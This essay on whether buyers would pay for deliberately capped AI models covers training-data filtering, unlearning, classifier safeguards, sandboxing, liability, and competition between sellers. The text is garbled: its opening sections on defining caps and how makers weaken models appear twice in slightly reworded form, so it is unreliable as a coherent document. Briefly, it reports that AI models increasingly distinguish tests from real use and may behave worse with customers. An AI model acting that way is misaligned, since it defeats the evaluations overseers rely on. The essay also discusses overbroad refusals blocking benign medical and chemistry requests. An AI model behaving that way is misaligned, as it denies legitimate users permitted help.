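# Is There a Market for Deliberately Weaker AI Sold as a Safety Feature?

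## What a deliberately weaker AI is and who might pay for it

The training that teaches a general-purpose AI model to program and answer scientific questions makes it useful to a vaccine researcher or a network administrator, but also to someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into a network. Some companies therefore sell a version with part of that ability missing or blocked, and present this as a safety feature. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards hand flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

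Limiting an AI's ability makes it less useful to the buyer, whereas most safety features, such as seat belts, leave a product about as useful as before. It is therefore not obvious why anyone would choose a limited AI, or why a maker would keep the limit once a rival offers a product that does the same job without it. Much depends on whom the limit protects and whom it disadvantages.

### What counts as a cap

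A capability cap is a limit that a maker deliberately puts on a product, leaving it less capable than it could have been. A model that plays chess badly just because nobody trained it well does not have a cap. A domain cap applies only to some subjects or tasks, such as cybersecurity.

Many of the weaker AI models on sale are cheaper tiers, meaning smaller or less capable models sold at a lower price with no safety claim implied. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that model costs $5 per million input tokens (the fragments of words by which companies bill usage) and $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. Choosing Opus 5 to save money is not evidence of demand for safety. But Anthropic also deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks,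 and that part of the product is a cap. Sales figures are hard to interpret because one model can be both a cheaper tier and a capped model.

An ordinary content refusal also differs from a cap. A model refuses to help a user defraud a relative because of what the user means to do, whereas a cap withholds an ability even from people with good reasons, such as an engineer who wants to test the defences of her own company's network. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic scores refusals of harmful requests, and mistaken refusals of harmless ones, separately from the cybersecurity safeguards. But a refusal policy so broad that it turns away most honest chemists is also a cap, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

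Finally, some safety work does not make a model less capable. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and to respect limits set by the user. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports progress on both alongside higher scores on ordinary work. Buyers give up nothing, so it is easy to see why they would accept this work.

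### How makers weaken a model, and what it costs harmless users

The least selective method is to sell a less capable model and withhold the stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale but restricted a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at cyberattacks. This method affects everybody, including people whose work has nothing to do with the danger. A lawyer who wants better contract drafts has to use the weaker model because the stronger one could be used to attack computer networks.

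A maker can limit a model more narrowly by removing text on a subject from its training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list passes about nine in ten documents as safe, and a classifier, a small AI system that sorts text into categories, checks the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they had not learned the removed subject after 10,000 steps of further training on it. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so a filtered model is less limited when it has web access.

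*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) shows more clearly how filtering affects people with innocent questions. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from the training data, as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. When asked the kind of health questions people type into a search engine, they produced nonsense or confident falsehoods; one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology, the neighbouring subject, and not noticeably in more distant subjects. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and medicine is much broader than weapons biology, so I don't expect the exact numbers to carry over.

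## What a deliberately weaker AI is and who might pay for it

Some AI companies sell models with certain abilities missing or blocked, and present this as a safety feature. They do so because the training that makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher or a network administrator also makes it useful to someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into a network. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards send flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

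Most safety features, such as seat belts, leave a product about as useful as before. A limit on an AI's ability makes the product less useful to the buyer, so it is not obvious why anyone would choose it, or why a maker would keep the limit once a rival offers a product that does the same job without it. The answers depend largely on whom the limit protects and who loses out because of it.

### What counts as a cap

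A capability cap is a limit that a maker deliberately places on a product, leaving it less capable than it could be. A model that plays chess badly because nobody knew how to train it better is not capped. A domain cap applies only to some subjects or tasks, such as cybersecurity.

Plenty of weaker AI is sold as a cheaper tier for reasons unrelated to caps. A cheaper tier is a smaller or weaker model sold at a lower price, with no safety claim implied. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model costs $5 per million input tokens (the fragments of words used for billing) and $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. Someone choosing Opus 5 to save money is not evidence of demand for safety. But Anthropic also deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity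 tasks, and that part of the product is a cap. Sales figures are hard to interpret when the same model is both a cheaper tier and capped.

An ordinary content refusal also differs from a cap, because it depends on what the user means to do, as when a model declines to help someone defraud a relative. A cap withholds an ability even from people with good reasons to use it, such as an engineer who wants to test the defences of her own company's network. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic reports on refusals, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests, separately from the cybersecurity safeguards. The boundary blurs when a refusal policy is so broad that it turns away most honest chemists, since such a policy is a cap even if its maker calls it something else.

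Some safety work does not make a model less capable. For example, developers train models to respect limits set by the user and to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports progress on both alongside higher scores on ordinary work. It is easy to see why buyers would accept this kind of safety work, since they give up nothing.

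### How makers weaken a model, and what it costs harmless users

The bluntest method is to sell a smaller or otherwise less capable model and withhold the stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale but restricted a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cybersecurity risks. This method affects everybody, whatever they use the model for. A lawyer who wants better contract drafts has to use the weaker model because of the harm the stronger one could do to a computer network.

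A maker can weaken a model more narrowly by removing text on a subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list passed about nine in ten documents as safe, and a classifier, a small AI system that sorts text into categories, checked the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The resulting models showed no loss in unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the forbidden material. They could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, so a filtered model with web access is less limited than it looks.

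*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) shows more clearly how filtering affects people with innocent questions. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data, as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. They answered the kind of health questions people type into a search engine with nonsense or confident falsehoods; one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology, the neighbouring subject, and did not fall noticeably in more distant subjects. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons biology, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the pattern probably does. Anyone with an honest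 question inside the filtered area gets a bad answer, and the maker cannot give the ability back to a doctor without more training.

Leaving out specialised training is a milder version of the same idea, but a model can still gain the skill as it becomes more capable in general. Opus 5 became much better at cybersecurity this way. Anthropic found it close to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, at finding software vulnerabilities, but still far behind at turning them into working attacks.

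Unlearning adjusts a finished model until it performs badly on the chosen subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as well targeted but fragile, with unintended effects on other abilities. Rathi and Radford found that, in their largest models, an attacker needed about a thirteenth as much retraining to undo unlearning as to undo their strongest form of filtering. This fragility matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

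A company that keeps its model on its own servers can instead leave the ability in place and guard it with classifiers that check inputs and outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the system can block it or hand it to a weaker model, called a fallback. Harmless users are affected by false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard treats as dangerous. Not all false positives are mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway, to lower the chance of missing a dangerous one. Safeguards can also lower test scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

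Operators of AI agents, which take actions such as editing files or sending messages, can limit what an agent may do, regardless of what it knows. They can confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot affect anything important, or require a person to approve certain steps. Bengio and colleagues consider sandboxing effective at limiting harm, but it also rules out tasks that require the agent to act directly on the outside world. Human approval is slow, and people tend to trust the machine more than they should. Buyers can often set these limits themselves, which is rarely true of the other methods.

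Trusted access makes a cap less of a burden by giving vetted users a version with some limits lifted. It works well with classifiers, since the maker can switch them off for one customer and leave them on for another. The cap still burdens harmless users who have to apply and wait, or who do not qualify. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, for example, only a set of US organisations could use it, so a legitimate laboratory in Lyon would have had to use the capped version.

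### Harm to outsiders

Economists call harm external when it falls on people other than the buyer and seller. If a criminal uses an AI model to find a hole in a hospital's network, the patients whose records end up for sale had no part in the transaction between the criminal and the AI company. Neither the criminal nor the company had to consider the patients' losses when agreeing on a price.

Caps vary widely in how much they benefit outsiders. A sandbox that stops an agent from deleting a firm's accounts protects the firm, so the firm has its own reasons to want it. Nearly all the benefit of a filter on weapons biology goes to outsiders. An honest buyer gets the same protection from the filter as any other member of the public, whether or not it pays for it.

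### Damaged goods

Companies also weaken products for reasons unrelated to safety. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, studied manufacturers that deliberately degrade some of their output so they can charge customers different prices. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but only with a button hidden under the plastic cover of the remote control. Owners who cut a hole in the cover got the features of the better model.

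Selling a degraded version alongside the full one can raise a seller's profit. Suppose software costs nothing to copy and there are two customers, one who values it at $100 and one who values it at $40. A seller with a single version does best by charging $100 and losing the second customer. If the seller adds a degraded version, worth $50 to the first customer and $36 to the second, it can charge $35 for that version and $84 for the full one. Each customer then buys the version meant for them, the seller takes in $119 instead of $100, and both customers are better off too. Deneckere and McAfee made the general point that damaging a good can leave everyone better off.

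The strategy works only if the damage removes a larger share of the product's value for some customers than for others. If the degraded version had kept 90% of its value for both customers, it would have been such a good deal for the first at $35 that the seller could not have charged more than $45 for the full version, and would have earned less than by selling one version. McAfee gives the exact condition. Let *v* be what a customer would pay for the full version, λ(*v*) what the same customer would pay for the degraded one, and *c* the cost of supplying either. Selling both is profitable when the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, for values of *v* near the price the seller would charge if it sold only the full version.

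Making an AI less intelligent overall would therefore fail as a pricing scheme if it reduced the model's value by the same proportion for every customer and copies cost next to nothing. Capping its ability in one domain could succeed if the customers who most need that ability are also willing to pay the most for the full model. That is a reason for some suspicion when a company describes a cap as a safety measure. A useful check is whether anyone can remove the limit by paying more. By that test, Fable 5 does not fit the damaged-goods pattern, because Anthropic listed it at the same price as the less restricted Mythos 5 and used vetting to decide who got which.

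McAfee adds that the practice requires market power. Where degrading the product saves no money, a competitive market would offer only the undamaged good.

### The buyer's calculation

A buyer who compares a capped version with an uncapped one can put the choice in dollars per year. The capped version wins when

D + L + P + A > V

where

- D is any price discount on the capped version;
- L is the buyer's own expected loss that the cap avoids and that insurance would not have covered, including damages the buyer would owe to others;
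- P is the cut in the buyer's insurance premium;
- A is the value of legal or contractual permission, for instance where a client allows the capped version on its systems and forbids the other;
- V is the value of the ability given up.

L excludes insured losses because the buyer already pays for them through the premium, and including them would count them twice. External harm has no separate term and enters the sum only if something turns it into a cost or benefit for the buyer.

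Suppose a cap would cost a firm $30,000 a year in lost ability but save it $10,000 a year in expected losses. The cap would also spare outsiders $200,000 a year in expected losses, which could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $200 million accident. The firm is offered no discount, premium cut or permission for accepting the cap, so D, P and A are all zero. It refuses because the cap would leave it $20,000 a year worse off, even though society as a whole would gain $180,000 a year.

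Suppose the law then makes the firm pay part of what outsiders lose. L rises by $2,000 for each percentage point.

| Share of outsiders' losses the firm must pay | L | V | The firm's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $10,000 | $30,000 | Uncapped |
| 5% | $20,000 | $30,000 | Uncapped |
| 10% | $30,000 | $30,000 | Indifferent |
| 20% | $50,000 | $30,000 | Capped |

The firm is indifferent at 10% and accepts the cap at anything higher. Liability can therefore change the decision even when it covers only a small share of the harm, at least when the harm to outsiders is large relative to the ability lost.

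The missing $20,000 could also come from one of the other terms, but someone needs a reason to supply it. A discount reduces the seller's revenue, and a seller who owes outsiders nothing gains little by paying customers to protect them. An insurer saves money only when its expected payouts fall, so if the firm is not liable to outsiders, sparing them $200,000 saves the insurer nothing. Permission can work without liability if a regulator or an important client cares enough to insist on the weaker AI.

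Society is sometimes better off when a firm refuses a cap. If this cap spared outsiders only $15,000 in losses, its total benefit would be $25,000, less than its $30,000 cost. Even a firm liable for all of outsiders' losses would then refuse it.

V also varies greatly between buyers of the same product. An accountant may never notice a cybersecurity cap, while a firm that tests networks may find the capped model close to useless. The accountant's acceptance is weak evidence of demand, because accepting a limit one never notices doesn't show a willingness to pay for it. For a buyer who wants the model in order to attack someone, V is the value of the attack, and a modest discount will not outweigh it. A cap against deliberate misuse therefore has to cover every version that an unvetted stranger can buy, so it also limits honest customers, whether or not they would have chosen it.

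## The case that buyers will pay for restraint

A company that uses an AI system usually bears most of the losses from the system's mistakes, so L is large in the buyer's calculation above. If a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank has to recover the money and explain the error to the customer. Such a buyer has a selfish reason to pay more for a system that fails less often, and sellers have a reason to supply one.

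The argument gets stronger as companies delegate more work to AI. An employee who reads every draft a chatbot writes will catch many of its errors, but an agent that changes thousands of files overnight can do a lot of damage before anyone checks its work. A buyer might then prefer an agent that cannot delete files to a more capable one that occasionally deletes the wrong ones. If enough buyers share that preference, sellers will compete on safety as well as price, even if no law requires it.

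Buyers will pay for a capability cap only if it saves them more than the lost ability is worth. They must also be able to tell a safer system from one whose seller merely says it is safer.

### A model of who invests in safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much companies would spend on safety if the buyers of AI bore the cost of accidents. In the model, one provider supplies an AI to several competing firms. The paper's example is travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agencies' reputations.

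Every company maximises its own profit. The provider earns access fees and pays for running the AI and for its own safety work. Each firm earns revenue from sales and pays for production, accidents, the access fee and any safety work it adds. The provider pays nothing for accidents but still gains from safety, because a firm that expects fewer accidents will pay a higher fee.

The companies act in this order:

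1. The provider chooses how much safety training data to use, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Each company anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the last one first and works backwards. A firm's cost per unit sold is

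c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where

- *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI;
- *b* is the extra cost from accidents before anyone adds safety data;
- β is how quickly more data reduces that extra cost;
- ρ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data suits a firm's work less well than the firm's own data.

A firm keeps adding data until the last piece saves only as much as it costs. If a piece of data costs λ, the firm wants a total safety level of

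k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A measures how sharply the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. To take invented numbers, let β be 1, let the firm's accident losses be $900,000 divided by the safety level, and let each unit of safety cost $1,000. The firm then wants a level of 30. If the provider's work already supplies 10, the firm buys the other 20.

Competition matters because of A. A firm with lower costs can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they got together to maximise their joint profit. It follows from Tsoy's formulas that competition multiplies A by

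(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, each firm wants a safety level about 53% above the one that would maximise joint profit.

A more crowded market isn't necessarily safer. Extra competitors also reduce each firm's sales, so each gains less from lower costs. With the same γ and β, going from two firms to five would lower the level each firm wants by about 17%.

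The provider may spend too little on safety even by the industry's own standard. Its safety work helps all the firms, but in each negotiation it captures only part of what that firm gains. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates separately.

Tsoy then adds regulators. An audit that enforces a minimum safety level changes nothing if firms already exceed it. A stricter minimum raises safety spending but lowers profits, and if it is too strict, firms may give up the AI or the provider may leave the market. Fines raise *b*. With β at 1, doubling *b* raises the safety level a firm wants by 41%. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending stays the same, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees.

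These results assume identical firms, perfect enforcement, and an AI that lowers costs without letting one firm drive out the rest. They apply to errors that become predictably rarer with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. The model does not include catastrophic risks, which are the usual reason for capping an AI's abilities in biology or cybersecurity.

### From spending money to giving up ability

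Tsoy also assumes that safety spending never makes the AI less useful. The extra data only helps a firm get closer to the balance of safety and usefulness it already wanted. But a cap, by definition, takes an ability away from the buyer.

The model can still describe a cap if *a* is allowed to rise. Competition then strengthens whichever motive the buyer already has, because A multiplies the buyer's net saving or loss from the cap. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot can no longer issue refunds. The agency saves 5 cents per booking in mistaken refunds and spends 3 cents on staff who now handle refunds. It should accept the cap for the 2-cent saving, and competition gives it more reason to. If the two figures were swapped, the agency would lose 2 cents per booking, and competition would give it more reason to refuse.

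Like the buyer's calculation, *c* leaves out harm to strangers unless someone makes the firm pay for it. The result therefore extends to limits on what a buyer's agent may do with the buyer's own money and files, but it does not support caps that protect outsiders.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic expects competition to spread safety more widely than this. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a statement of the company's purpose and values, describes a "race to the top" in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". It also states Anthropic's belief that building trustworthy systems is a shared responsibility, "and the market agrees". At an event in December 2025, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to a summary of WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward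 Safe AI*, which also compares publishing a model's limits and failures to publishing a car's crash tests.

The idea is that when one company adopts a safety practice, people come to expect it and rivals have to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and he said the other companies followed within months. This is evidence that rivals copy each other, but publishing a policy costs much less than withholding an ability that customers use.

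Amodei also said that Anthropic could remove a very narrow range of dangerous abilities without making its models commercially unviable. If he is right, V is close to zero for most customers, and a cap could survive with very little demand as long as buyers tolerated it.

Some evidence suggests that business customers act on safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes a manager at the software company Salesforce, whose customers pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. The pressure came especially from finance and health care, where mistakes are expensive. But Kahn also reports that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about, above all programming. An Anthropic executive described customers' trust as a matter of the model rarely making things up and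 doing what they ask.

Those are abilities, so a company that picks Claude because it invents fewer facts is buying a more capable product, and its choice is weak evidence that it would accept a less capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic advertised new models whose safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers may well accept a cap and dislike only its false positives, but Anthropic evidently did not think more frequent interventions would sell.

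### Safety as marketing

Some people think the warnings are the sales pitch. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, expresses sympathy for this view in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026). Anthropic put Fable on sale only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. On the cynical reading, the cap is a way to advertise the power of the model behind it, so customers would be paying for that power and tolerating the cap.

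Thompson himself thinks that Anthropic believes what it says, and that this helps it commercially. Its mission helps it recruit researchers who worry about AI, and OpenAI lost many people to Anthropic. Safety also gives Anthropic a reason for decisions that also suit its business. With Fable, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for business customers whose plans had promised it would keep none. It said it needed the data to catch jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. Thompson compares this to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users, as they often are.

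None of these advantages requires a customer to pay for a cap. Safety could be worth billions to Anthropic through its staff and data even if every customer preferred the uncapped model.

When a CFR interviewer suggested that Anthropic's mission was all marketing, Dario Amodei cited decisions that had cost the company money. He said Anthropic had funded research into the inner workings of AI models for about four years before that research had any commercial value. It had also delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT made chatbots famous. Anthropic separately says that it gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. Costly actions like these are better evidence of sincerity than warnings are, though companies also spend money on their reputations expecting to earn it back.

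The company's October 2026 filing to go public offers weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, even though the warnings might put investors off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the document played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

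A seller's motives for capping its AI don't show whether customers want the cap. Customers may dislike a cap that the seller sincerely believes in, or reward one that it keeps for cynical reasons.

### What people say they would pay

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents could support standards without paying anything, so the result doesn't show that they would pay for restraint.

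*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a more demanding method, a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. The 14,239 respondents judged proposed policies for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Making safety a policy's objective raised the chance that a respondent chose it by 12.5 percentage points, though the effect ranged from about 1 point in one country to 22 in another. Putting technology firms in charge lowered that chance by 2.9 points, which is slightly discouraging for voluntary caps. Respondents who want a rule that binds everyone may still buy the uncapped model without one, since one person's refusal would protect almost nobody.

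Researchers have estimated what people would pay for other features of AI. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. Each user was shown six pairs of imaginary subscriptions and chose one or neither from each pair. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people might read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its AI on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because these features varied independently, Zou could estimate how large a price difference would offset each one.

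| Feature | Average value per month |
| --- | --- |
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

Users valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. These choices were hypothetical, and only 18% of users said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Still, the results suggest that people would pay a substantial amount for a feature that protects them personally. Some safety measures may reduce that value, since a company that investigates misuse may want staff to read suspicious conversations.

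Greater trust did not always mean greater market share. Among people who ranked both products, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT. But 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, the highest share of any assistant in Zou's survey, so a trusted product can do well with a small group of customers. Many of them probably chose Claude for programming, where its share was 33%.

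*PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised AI assistants, uses a method that could give a better answer. Participants state the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers pick one assistant at random. Only participants who bid at least the researchers' cost can buy the subscription, and they pay that cost. The bid does not affect the price, so participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at £4 would miss out at a price of £3 if they bid £2, and might have to pay £5 if they bid £6. Researchers could run the same procedure with a capped and an uncapped version of one model. The difference between the bids would show how large a discount people need to accept the cap, or how much extra they would pay for it.

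### What happened with cars

"Safety doesn't sell" is an old saying in the car industry, and people often trace it to Ford's 1956 models. Ford advertised a safety package with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest, and it sold seat belts and padded dashboards as extras. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and the industry concluded that safety features didn't attract buyers.

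Production figures make it hard to argue that Ford's 1956 safety campaign was a disaster. Ford's output fell 3%, from about 1.45 million cars in the 1955 model year to about 1.41 million in 1956, while Chevrolet's fell 8%, from about 1.70 million to 1.57 million. Chevrolet had been ahead before the campaign began, and the whole market was shrinking after a record year. The figures don't prove that safety helped Ford, because styling and prices changed too.

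Buyers in 1956 also had no independent way to compare the safety of different cars. That changed when the American government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s and when Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, started in 1997. In Euro NCAP's first round of tests, the Rover 100 got one star out of four for protecting adult occupants, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. The car was based on a design from 1980, so the rating probably brought forward a withdrawal that was already coming. Manufacturers had complained that the tests were too hard, but within a few years they were advertising their star ratings.

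Euro NCAP also rated how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, but carmakers improved more slowly on that rating. For years, cars with five stars for protecting their occupants commonly had only one or two for protecting pedestrians. Buyers could check both ratings, since the same organisation published them, but the pedestrian rating measured protection for other people. European law began to require pedestrian protection in new car designs in 2005. A limit that stops an AI from leaking its owner's files is like occupant protection, while a filter on weapons biology is like pedestrian protection.

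Airlines, by contrast, avoided advertising that might make people think of a crash, even pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work (Fortune, 2026). Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s with a campaign about its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Fortune that this persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe". An AI company that sells itself on safety runs a similar risk, because a single well-known failure could discredit its claim.

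### Whether a buyer can check

If buyers cannot tell which AI is safer, a company that spends heavily on safety can charge no more than one that only claims to, so it cannot recover the extra spending. Crash ratings dealt with this problem for cars because any laboratory with the right equipment can crash a car into a barrier, and the car behaves the same way on the road.

AI models are harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. A model may also behave worse with customers than it did in testing.

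Ordinary users also know little about what they are buying. About 60% of those in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations, which is much easier to find out than whether a biology safeguard works. Those who did know used 0.34 more privacy tools on average, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Knowledge may therefore create more demand than concern does.

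Experience helps buyers judge some kinds of safety. Among people who knew of Claude, 76% of users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of non-users, although people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. But someone can use an AI every day for years and learn a lot about its reliability without learning how it would respond to a terrorist.

A buyer can see part of a domain cap directly by asking a question in the restricted subject and getting a refusal or a weaker answer. This shows the buyer what capability is lost, but it takes expert testers to find out whether a determined attacker could get past the cap, and buyers can't observe the attacks it prevents. Business buyers could rely on an independent certificate, perhaps one that an insurer accepts, but only if the certifier tests the version customers use and repeats the test when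 the maker changes it.

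## The case that competition removes any cap

A buyer who can check a cap, and even likes it, still needs someone willing to sell it. Sellers compete with one another, and on the pessimistic view competition strips out any limit that costs them customers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Customers choose an AI largely for what it can do.
2. A capability cap takes away something that at least some of them use.
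3. A rival can sell a similar model without the cap.
4. Those customers move to the rival, and the capped seller either accepts the loss or drops the cap.

Competition can remove a cap even when no seller is reckless. A seller could believe firmly in its cap, watch its customers leave, and conclude that the capped product can't protect anyone if no one buys it.

The argument is weaker when the cap is so narrow that few customers notice it. It also depends on a rival having a nearly equal model, because a seller a year ahead of its rivals could cap its model heavily and still sell the best one.

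### Tools and agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen applied this reasoning to AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He was answering Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build advanced AI as a tool. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent AI also takes the action. Keeping an AI in tool form therefore caps its capabilities.

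Gwern objects on economic grounds that people want results, not advice. A driver would rather arrive than get good directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that becomes worthless in microseconds.

Human approval also slows a firm down more, relative to competitors that skip it, as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes an AI 30 minutes and a person another 30 minutes to check. Skipping the check cuts the total from 60 minutes to 30, which makes the firm twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes with the check and 3 without it, so skipping the check makes the firm eleven times as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that if one step takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast.

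The human check may also eventually stop making the work safer. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

His other objection is that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI that can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem will often give better answers than one that can't. If so, taking away an AI's ability to act also makes it a worse adviser.

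Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool. The agent can match the tool by declining to act, and it does better when acting helps. The same reasoning applies to every cap, since an uncapped model can do whatever the capped one can. But the proof shows only that the uncapped model is at least as good, so some buyers may gain nothing from it. The proof also assumes that the agent has learned when to do nothing, which a buyer worried about deleted files may doubt.

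Gwern's forecast has held up well, because the leading companies now sell agents that write and run software with little supervision. The limit on acting now exists mainly as a setting that buyers can turn on to protect themselves.

### What restraint costs the seller

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe the same pressure from the seller's side in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They list several ways careful development can cost a company money. It can make the product perform worse, for example when a maker limits the speed of its self-driving cars. It can mean turning down revenue, for example when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. It also takes time, which can hurt a company if the first to market wins customers who then find it hard to switch, or hires the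 scarce researchers.

Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better than the company that moved first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, where moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Even companies that expect to compete indefinitely have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

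### A game with two sellers

A simple game shows how two sellers can both drop a cap that both would like to keep. The table gives one seller's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, for each combination of choices. The other seller faces the same figures.

| | Rival keeps its cap | Rival drops its cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller keeps its cap | 100 | 60 |
| Seller drops its cap | 130 | 90 |

If the rival keeps its cap, the seller earns 130 by dropping its own and 100 by keeping it. If the rival drops its cap, the seller earns 90 by dropping its own and 60 by keeping it. The seller earns 30 more by dropping its cap, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their caps. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns 90 when both could have earned 100 by keeping their caps.

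Now suppose that a regulator charges any uncapped seller a penalty of 35. If its rival keeps the cap, a seller earns 95 by dropping its own and 100 by keeping it. If the rival has dropped the cap, those earnings fall to 55 and 60. Both sellers therefore keep their caps, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 30 has this effect. With a penalty of 20, both sellers still drop their caps, and each ends up with 70. The expected penalty must exceed 30, so if the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 120.

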